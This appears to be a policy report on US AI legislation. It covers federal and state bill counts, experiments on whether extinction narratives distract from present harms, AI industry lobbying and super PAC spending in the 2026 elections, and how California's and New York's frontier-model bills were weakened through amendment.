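The paper's figures on economic sectors fit the national security view better than either of the others. National security comes up in 415 of the documents (61%) and finance in 93 (14%). Yet in a late 2025 MIT survey of 272 experts, the median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks. Finance comes up less often in the documents partly because banks already have to follow many general laws, which AGORA leaves out.

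### What the federal count leaves out

The same exclusion lowers the count for discrimination. AGORA does not normally include laws that apply to AI without being about AI, so the 37 documents do not include Title VII, the statute behind the race claim in *Mobley v. Workday*. There is no comparable omission for loss of control, because no general federal law covers it. The real difference between the two is therefore probably larger than 37 to 10, at least on paper. In practice, the Trump administration has stopped using much of civil-rights law against software, which a count of documents does not reflect.

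Hung and colleagues also count bills and enacted laws together, so a bill that died in committee has the same weight in their figures as an executive order that bound every agency. The percentages are best read as a measure of what federal officials and members of Congress wrote about.

The scoring is only roughly reliable. Before the full run, the mapping project compared several language models with human experts on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that the model tends to count a risk as covered when a document only uses the language of governance. The Initiative also does not stand by the result for "governance failure", which ranked second of 24 categories with 267 mentions, because the model did not interpret the concept well enough. Systematic validation is still under way. If the model exaggerates coverage about equally for every risk, the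 comparison between weapons and discrimination is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

Finally, the data end on 20 January 2026, before the June order on frontier models, the export controls on Anthropic and the House bills on catastrophic risk. An update today would almost certainly raise the figures for cyberattacks and for AI pursuing its own goals. The paper also combines six years into one total, so it can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell as coverage of catastrophic risk rose, and the second view needs other evidence.

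### What Congress has enacted

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) avoids the problem of dead bills by looking only at enacted laws. It examines all 147 AI-related enactments in the AGORA archive from January 2020 to March 2025. An "enactment" can be a single section of a long law, so the count is higher than the number of separate laws. All but 36 came from the annual defense authorization acts, which Congress treats as bills it must pass.

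Most of the 147 enactments took mild steps, such as commissioning studies, funding research or training, bringing officials and companies together, or telling an agency to write guidance. One gave grants for high-school military cadets to study subjects including AI. Very few set performance requirements for an AI system. AGORA also has a category for incentives to comply, such as penalties. The Emerging Technology Observatory, the Georgetown group that runs the archive, left that category out of the analysis because the enactments so rarely included such incentives.

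Security was the most common risk in these laws, followed by reliability and then safety. These labels can mislead, since "safety" covered both a review of ways to defend against AI-enabled biological attacks and efforts to ensure that military vehicles could navigate without GPS. Among harms to people, harm to health or safety was the most common, followed by violations of rights. One example of a rights issue was a study of how criminals exploit the personal data of service members and their families.

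For five years, Congress placed almost no binding duties on AI companies about either kind of risk. The most important exception for near-term risks, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's duty to remove intimate images, became law two months after the study's data end.

The defense act for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, continued the pattern. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts 37 AI-related sections in it, while Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen provisions. One section set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon to make policy for advanced systems, including any that approach human-level general intelligence. The committee expires at the end of 2027. Another section gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Congress has legislated about very advanced AI, but here it did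 so for the military's own use and placed no new duty on the companies building such AI to keep it under control.

### Counting state laws

Hung and colleagues' table has no state equivalent. The closest study, *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), applies the same MIT list of risks to reports instead of bills. It found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published something. The reports gave more attention to the benefits of AI than to its risks in every sector, and usually covered the risks briefly and vaguely. These findings give little support to the idea that any one danger dominates state policy, and many state officials were at least as interested in attracting the industry.

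For laws, the best breakdown by subject is in Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, published by the Institute for Family Studies. It covers 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Some laws appear under more than one heading:

- 85 concerned the government's own use of AI or set up committees and task forces.
- 82 dealt with deepfakes, mostly sexual images and election material.
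- 46 concerned education.
- 24 dealt with high-risk automated decisions and discrimination.
- 19 required transparency from developers or users of AI.
- 10 regulated chatbots.

The institute's count has no separate heading for catastrophic risk. It puts the frontier-model laws of California and New York, the only two of their kind in those years, under transparency. By this count, states clearly gave priority to near-term harms, but deepfakes drew the most laws, more than three times as many as discrimination. A deepfake has an identifiable victim and usually a malicious author, and both political parties dislike deepfakes. The institute wants Congress to leave states free to protect children, so it has an interest in presenting state law as sensible and consistent. That is a reason to doubt its conclusion that the laws reveal what "Americans want", but less of a reason to doubt its count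 of deepfake laws.

Only 33 of the 276 laws contained rules specifically for companies that develop or use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted bills that might affect private companies and found 210 in 2025, of which 20 had passed. It also reported that legislators had moved away from requiring impact assessments, in which a company examines its system for problems such as bias, and toward requiring that people be told they are dealing with an AI. A rejected applicant may learn from such a notice that software was involved, but not whether it was fair.

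Counts of introduced bills deserve more suspicion. Politicians who want to preempt state law often cite more than 1,000 state AI bills in a year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed these bills in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* and judged that roughly 40% were not really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest imposed no specific requirements on developers. He would be surprised if more than 40 or so proposals a year mattered for frontier development. An ACLU topic analysis (2026) similarly found many bills that create task forces.

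### Three experiments on distraction

Researchers can directly test the psychological part of the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

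Each experiment had four groups. One read five news headlines, with the articles' opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate problems such as bias, and a third about the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. That question seemed to mix likelihood with impact, so in the second study they rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study, they answered all three questions.

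As one would expect, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The distraction argument depends on how the same headlines affected people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p-value |
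|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

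A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by luck alone.

If the headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result, which the text describes more carefully as no consistent evidence of distraction. In the third study, participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause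 immediate harms than existential ones.

Participants in the experiments saw only five headlines on one afternoon, so the results cannot show how years of news coverage affect people, or editors deciding what to print.

### Committee time and legislative bargains

Even if the result holds for the general public, Congress works under different constraints. A survey participant can become more worried about extinction and still rate their concern about biased hiring software at eight out of ten. But a congressional committee with time for only 20 hearings a year would have to cancel five to add five on loss of control. The canceled hearings might be about AI discrimination, but they could equally be about broadband or weather satellites, in which case AI as a whole would get more time. The experiments don't show which would happen.

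Legislative time is scarce. Hung and colleagues found that several AI provisions took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. The longest delay they report was 664 days, for a section on a National Weather Service research fellowship that probably drew little opposition.

Bargaining can also explain why a bill omits a risk. Suppose a bill has one part on discrimination and another on catastrophic risk. If the discrimination part would lose the bill ten votes it needs and the other part would lose none, the sponsors will probably drop the discrimination part, however much their voters care about it. This may be why the Great American AI Act omits discrimination. If so, concern about catastrophe did not crowd out the discrimination provisions, because a bill about discrimination alone would have lacked the same votes.

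Showing crowding out in Congress would require evidence that a committee was ready to act on a present harm but set it aside to work on catastrophic risks. Staff calendars, successive drafts or interviews with aides might provide that evidence. No study of that kind has found an example.

### What happened after attention to extinction rose

Public interest in existential risk rose sharply in spring 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and the two open letters. If that interest crowded out attention to present harms, signs of this should have appeared in the following months.

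US policy in 2023 showed little sign that concern about existential risk was crowding out attention to present harms. Biden's executive order that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The British AI summit in November is better evidence of crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risks concerned subjects related to existential risk, and one covered threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said other bodies were better placed to deal with present harms.

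Groups working on present harms did not run short of money either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. That is about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant. Timnit Gebru's research institute also got a larger grant than before. On 1 November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on similar problems. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have predated the change in mood.

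Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the spring. In a simple statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer for copyright. Most topics showed no clear effect. Searches are weak evidence, since one news story can lead people to look up several subjects, and "copyright" covers much more than AI.

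*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, considers the distraction argument premise by premise and calls it "largely unsupported". That seems right for 2023, but these trends show only that attention to present harms did not fall. It might have grown faster if nobody had been talking about extinction.

The states provide a longer record. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws enacted by 1 July and describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. If fear of catastrophe had caused this collapse, frontier-model laws should have taken the place of those protections. But only Illinois was about to enact one, and Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections.

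Legislation on chatbots grew. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots in those six months, eight where Republicans controlled both the legislature and the governor's office and six where Democrats did. At least six more laws restricted how health insurers use AI. Babwah Brennen suspects that Trump's December order, which made an exception for child safety, had some influence. So one near-term harm lost support while others gained it, which looks more like legislators seeking topics both parties can vote for than like catastrophic risk crowding out near-term harms.

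The figures above can't settle all of this disagreement, because people can accept them and still differ on how likely extinction is. A critic who thinks the chance is negligible will regard even one hearing on it as a waste, whether or not it delayed anything else, while someone who puts the chance at 10% will think Congress has barely started.

### Tools that serve both aims

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that Congress does not have to choose between present harms and catastrophic risks, because concern about each strengthens the case for regulating the other. Their example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A company may do this to stop its model from producing abusive text, but the same exercise can reveal how easily someone could manipulate the model and how much dangerous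 information it contains. They add that amending an existing law about present harms to cover new dangers is easier than starting again. Fear of catastrophe may in turn win over politicians who would not have supported a law about privacy or bias.

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, make the more practical case. They list policies that people worried about either kind of risk could support for their own reasons:

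- more technical staff in government, and better pay for them
- research into how to measure what AI systems can do and how they fail
- independent audits, perhaps starting with AI systems that federal agencies buy
- a public system for reporting AI incidents, with powers to investigate, as in aviation
- clear rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm

They also warn that the feud helps opponents of regulation, who do not distinguish between its two sides. One venture capitalist's manifesto listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy".

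The argument is strongest for staff and measurement, because an official who knows how to test a model for bias can also test whether it helps with weapons. It is weaker for audits and incident reports, because a law has to specify what auditors look for and what counts as an incident. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) compares several bills that would license private auditors. The two House bills of 2026 would have auditors assess catastrophic risk, so an audit could omit whether a company's model treats Black and white applicants alike. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would instead create a voluntary license for organizations with rigorous methods for whatever risks they assess, which could include discrimination.

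Tokson and colleagues were also too hopeful about the politics. Alarm about hacking and models escaping did lead Republicans to support federal rules in 2026, but those rules did not cover discrimination.

The two camps have worked together most visibly against preemption. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation hosted the press conference where the Leadership Conference attacked the June draft. Consumer advocates have also used safety researchers' work. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited Adler's work on state bills to rebut the claim that states were stifling the industry.

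However, preemption is an unusually easy issue to form an alliance around. A broad federal ban on state AI laws would have threatened both Colorado's discrimination law and California's frontier law, so both sides could oppose it without agreeing on what should replace it. When the FRONTIER Act included a narrower clause that mainly threatened state laws on catastrophic risk, Public Knowledge came to support the bill, while Americans for Responsible Innovation still wanted changes.

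## What lobbying and election money have changed

AI companies and their investors spent record sums on lobbying and elections in 2025 and 2026. Public filings show who gave the money and roughly where it went, but much less about what it achieved. The best evidence of its effects comes from following particular bills to see which provisions legislators dropped and who had asked them to.

### What lobbying reports disclose

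Lobbying firms and organizations that employ their own lobbyists must file a federal report every three months under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Each report lists the client, the lobbyists and the total spent on lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000. It also lists the issues, often with bill numbers, and the chambers of Congress and agencies that the lobbyists contacted.

A lobbying client does not have to disclose its position on a bill. A company that reports lobbying on the FRONTIER Act may want Congress to pass it, reject it or change a single clause. The client also does not have to divide its lobbying total among issues, so a company that lobbies on AI, child safety and energy in the same quarter reports one sum for all three.

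The reports also leave out much of the persuasion. Someone generally counts as a lobbyist only after contacting officials more than once and spending at least 20% of their time for a client on lobbying, so a chief executive who occasionally calls a senator may not qualify. The federal law also doesn't cover lobbying of state officials, so Dario Amodei's call to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 would not appear in a federal report.

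### How much companies and their critics spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

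OpenAI spent $1.2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, its highest quarterly total up to then. Its filing listed copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy, AI transparency and energy infrastructure, among other issues. All the major laboratories were also following government safety standards closely. Much of this concerns near-term harm or business costs, so the companies are evidently lobbying about more than catastrophic risks.

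Lobbying on AI has grown far beyond the AI companies. Public Citizen found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26% of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025, as Moore reports in *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). That was 168% more than in 2022. Public Citizen searched lobbying reports for mentions of AI, autonomous systems or data centers, so the count presumably includes lobbyists who spent little time on AI, such as a hospital lobbyist concerned with one AI clause in a health bill. Moore also gives a figure of 6,110 lobbyists for 2025, which can't be a count of the same people and may include a lobbyist once for each client.

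Lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026).

Companies greatly outnumber the groups that want stronger rules. Of the 100 organizations with the most AI lobbyists in 2025, 91 were corporations or corporate trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55. How much safety and civil-rights groups spend on AI is hard to measure. The Leadership Conference, for example, also lobbies on voting and policing, and its reports do not break down spending by issue.

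Tax law also limits some of these groups. A charity that chooses the tax code's expenditure test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large its budget. At its third-quarter rate, Meta spends that much in about 16 days. Some charities get around the limit by setting up a separate "social welfare" organization, which has no such cap.

Some opponents of the AI companies are much richer than others. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, an amount Bloomberg Government compares to Nvidia's lobbying spending.

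Anthropic, one of the three companies in the $7.5 million lobbying total, supports some binding rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was therefore exaggerating about lobbying when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", and his claim is wrong about election spending.

### The super PACs of 2026

AI donors copied their approach from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars helping friendly candidates in both parties and attacking unfriendly ones. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In 2025 Congress passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar.

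Two AI super PAC networks dominated the congressional races of 2026. The details below come from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Light regulation and a single national standard | Stronger AI safeguards |
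| Main donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through a nonprofit called Public First Action |
| Reported funding | $125 million from these donors | $40 million from Anthropic to the nonprofit |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

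Meta set up two super PACs, American Technology Excellence Project and Meta California, and pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to them in 2025, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against money in politics. Moore later put the company's commitment at $65 million. The committees focus on state elections, which makes sense for a company that wants to influence AI law, since states write most of it.

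The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given by late September to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which don't name their donors. That total includes money from both supporters and opponents of regulation, so it measures the industry's interest in the election rather than its opposition to regulation. It also counts donations rather than spending. AI super PACs spent much less, $79 million, on the 68 House and Senate seats where they were active.

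Public First's money is harder to trace. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not pay for election activity. But Public First Action gave about $24 million to its three super PACs, and as a social welfare organization it does not have to disclose its other donors. Even if the group followed Anthropic's condition, $40 million for policy work could have freed other donations for campaign advertisements. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the super PAC network.

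### What the advertisements talked about

Most voters who saw these groups' advertisements would not have learned that AI companies were involved. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one that praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's two arms similarly ran pro-Trump and anti-Trump messages for different audiences.

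AI was unpopular with voters in both parties, so an openly pro-AI message could have hurt the candidate it was meant to help. The groups' message about AI was meant for politicians. A member of Congress who benefits from $500,000 of advertising about immigration can easily find out who paid for it and what they want from AI policy. The groups can therefore influence AI law through elections without persuading voters about AI.

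Candidates were more willing to talk about holding technology companies accountable. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements on the subject. It puts the spending at up to $60 million and reports only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns for this kind of message and has an interest in making it look successful, but the themes it lists are still informative. Most linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption. Others dealt with children's safety or the use of AI to deny health coverage, and some warned of AI's dangers more generally. Near-term harms were much more prominent than catastrophe in the messages candidates thought would win votes.

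### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier-model law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged another $3.5 million for Bores, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

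Those sums total almost $27 million, the figure in the headline of hashmag.gr's *Ο πόλεμος μεσολάβησης των 27 εκατομμυρίων δολαρίων για τον Άλεξ Μπόρες*. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks alone. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, the most in any House primary of the cycle.

Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Its advertisements attacked Bores over his former job at the data company Palantir, which worked for the immigration authorities. Bores had quit because of that work. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's donors.

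Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future had singled out Bores, but the nomination in a heavily Democratic district still went to a candidate running on AI safety. Nobody can say whether the group's money caused Bores's defeat. The side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and Lasher was a strong candidate regardless of AI.

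The money may have had more effect on other politicians. Bores warned that the attacks would discourage state and federal legislators from regulating AI. A legislator with no rich allies might well decide to avoid the subject after seeing $8 million of hostile advertising. But in the same race, a sponsor of AI legislation attracted $15 million in support, which might encourage someone else to write a bill.

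### The November results

The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. At that point Leading the Future had $34 million in cash across its network, and it finished the election with just over $20 million. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thinks the companies underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

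The competitive race on which the industry spent the most was for the Senate in South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won by about four points. Sataua puts the spending for Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. The results in seven of the races that Sataua and White describe were as follows.

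| Race | Network | Position | Result for that side |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, with a pro-data-center group | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
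| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

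These results are weak evidence about AI policy. Democrats won control of both chambers from January, according to Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, and five of the six Republicans in the table whom AI groups supported lost. Most of them would probably have lost even without the AI money. Buckhout's race is a partial exception, because the money became an issue. A Democratic advertisement attacked her for having an AI super PAC's support, and a group that wants stronger AI rules spent $612,000 against her.

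### Why win rates overstate influence

Super PACs often publicize the share of their candidates who won. That share can be high even if their money had no effect, because they choose which races to enter. Suppose a group supports 80 candidates who would each have a 95% chance of winning without its help and 20 who would each have a 50% chance. It can expect 76 + 10 = 86 of the 100 to win without spending anything.

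A Fairshake spokesman claimed 86 winners in 93 races in 2026, or 92%. But White reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that the group won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost. White's tracker, *Election results*, shows a similar gap for crypto and AI money combined in primaries. The donors got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of the money was on the winning side.

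A more useful measure would compare each candidate's result with what forecasters expected before the group spent anything. Even that would miss part of the effect, because an incumbent who was always going to win may still be grateful for $300,000, or may vote with the industry to avoid being targeted as Bores was. In a related experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had an advocacy group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings, and varied whether the request described the attendees as donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when it described them as donors.

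That experiment concerned ordinary campaign donors and access, not super PACs or votes on bills. But it makes the safe-seat strategy look less wasteful, and it means that November's poor results do not prove the spending failed. White argues that crypto's power in Congress depended on fear of its super PACs and that the losses will reduce this fear. The same may be true of AI, but that will only become clear when the new Congress votes.

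### SB 1047: amendments, then a veto

State bills provide better evidence, because anyone can compare their successive texts. California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. The bill did not deal with biased hiring, deepfakes or other near-term harms.

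In August 2024 the legislature weakened it in several ways:

- It removed the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state agency for overseeing developers.
- It limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm, although the state could still ask a court to stop dangerous conduct.
- It no longer required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.
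- It replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty of "reasonable care".

Anthropic had asked for the first two changes in a public letter that July. After the amendments, it told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Both chambers passed it, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

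This is a clear case of a company getting a legislature to weaken protection against catastrophic risk. There is also a fairly strong case that industry blocked the bill, though it does not depend much on lobbying budgets. In his veto message, Newsom noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor has reasons to worry about what those companies think even if they give nothing to his campaign. The bill's supporters, who included Elon Musk and Hollywood's actors' union, also had some power.

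In the month before the veto, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI, by his office's count, including laws on deepfakes, watermarking and training data. California therefore acted on several near-term harms while rejecting its main bill on catastrophic risk. This pattern fits the institutional view, but it is not good evidence that companies steered the state toward near-term harms, because industry also opposed some of these laws.

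### SB 53: what survived

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend a different approach. In their June 2025 report, they favored transparency, whistleblower protections and outside verification of companies' safety claims. Wiener then expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, along those lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto.

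| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to avoid critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutting down a model | Developer must be able to do so | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
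| Penalties | Tied to the cost of training the model, if it causes serious harm | Up to $1 million per violation |

In the summer of 2025, SB 53 still required audits starting in 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in September, shortly before the final vote. The change moved the bill toward the position of technology trade groups, which had opposed it, and away from what Newsom's own experts had recommended. This comes close to meeting the second step of Daniel Carpenter's test for capture, but the third step remains unproven because the bill's texts don't show who asked for the deletion.

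OpenAI's request is better documented. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already accepted similar European or federal ones. The final law contains a narrower provision, which lets the state accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own. Anthropic endorsed the bill.

All of these losses concerned catastrophic risk, because that was the bill's subject, but California bills on near-term harms did no better that autumn. Newsom vetoed one that would have restricted employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers, and another that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Legislators postponed a broad bill on automated decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Business groups had opposed all three. As with frontier models, Newsom did sign a weaker bill on chatbots, which requires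 companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

### The RAISE Act before and after amendment

New York's RAISE Act went through the same process faster. As introduced, it required annual outside audits and protected whistleblowers. Its sponsors, Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, dropped both provisions before the legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it the following year, which gives the governor a great deal of power over its final terms.

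In November Leading the Future announced that Bores would be its first target. In December Hochul proposed replacing most of the act with the text of SB 53. The sponsors negotiated to restore some of the original text, and she signed the act later that month.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
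| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Reporting safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The most important loss was the ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk. Without it, a developer may release such a model if the developer follows its own published framework and makes the required reports. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days, and gained the new office.

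Hochul asked for these changes after technology companies and investors had urged her to veto or weaken the act, and the result was close to what many of them wanted. She also had her own reason to copy California, because companies can comply more cheaply with two laws that match. President Trump's order against state AI laws, signed a week or so before she acted, gave her another reason to avoid an unusual law. Industry pressure plausibly contributed, but its effect can't be separated from these other motives. The attack on Bores did not stop the act from becoming law.

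### Illinois and the next states

By late July 2026 the FRONTIER Act's sponsors had added Illinois to California and New York as states whose frontier-safety laws they wanted to preempt. In spring 2026 OpenAI supported a separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would protect frontier developers from liability for mass casualties if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it.

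OpenAI later cited the state's frontier law as a model when it objected to the stricter bill in Massachusetts. In a common pattern, companies that failed to prevent a first law may come to defend it as the proper limit for later ones, as Hochul's use of SB 53 also illustrates. A weak provision in one state can therefore affect several others, so an early amendment is more valuable to a company than the size of that state's market would suggest.

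### Blocking, weakening and redirecting

Research on lobbying suggests that it is easier to block a change than to obtain one. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for a book published in 2009. They found that the side with more money did not reliably win, and that defenders of existing policy had a large advantage. Congress's failure to pass a general AI safety or discrimination law is therefore poor evidence of the industry's power, because most bills fail, including many that no company opposes.

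The same advantage has worked against AI companies when they wanted a new law. Leading the Future's main goal is a national standard that overrides state laws, which only Congress can enact. Congress had still not passed one after two years of lobbying and more than $100 million in donations. Companies have been more successful in the states, where they could ask a single governor for a veto or an amendment.

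The evidence that industry weakened rules is stronger than the evidence that it blocked them. Audits disappeared from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 1047's duty of care and New York's ban on releasing dangerous models also disappeared. The remaining duties are mostly to publish a policy, follow it and report incidents. In one case, the August 2024 amendments, a named company had asked for specific changes and got them. In the others, the texts moved toward what companies wanted, but elected officials also had their own reasons for the changes.

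There is little sign that lobbying has shifted attention between the harms of chatbots and automated decisions and those of frontier models. Companies opposed the strict bills on both, and Colorado weakened its discrimination law in much the same way. Companies have instead shifted the legal duties from preventing harm to disclosing information. People at risk of either kind of harm can therefore learn more about the systems but get little protection if a company makes a bad decision.

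Election money has not yet had a comparable effect on any federal law. The members of Congress it helped elect take office in January 2027, and researchers could then compare their votes on AI bills with those of similar members who had no such support. The comparison will be difficult because super PACs mostly support candidates who already agree with them.

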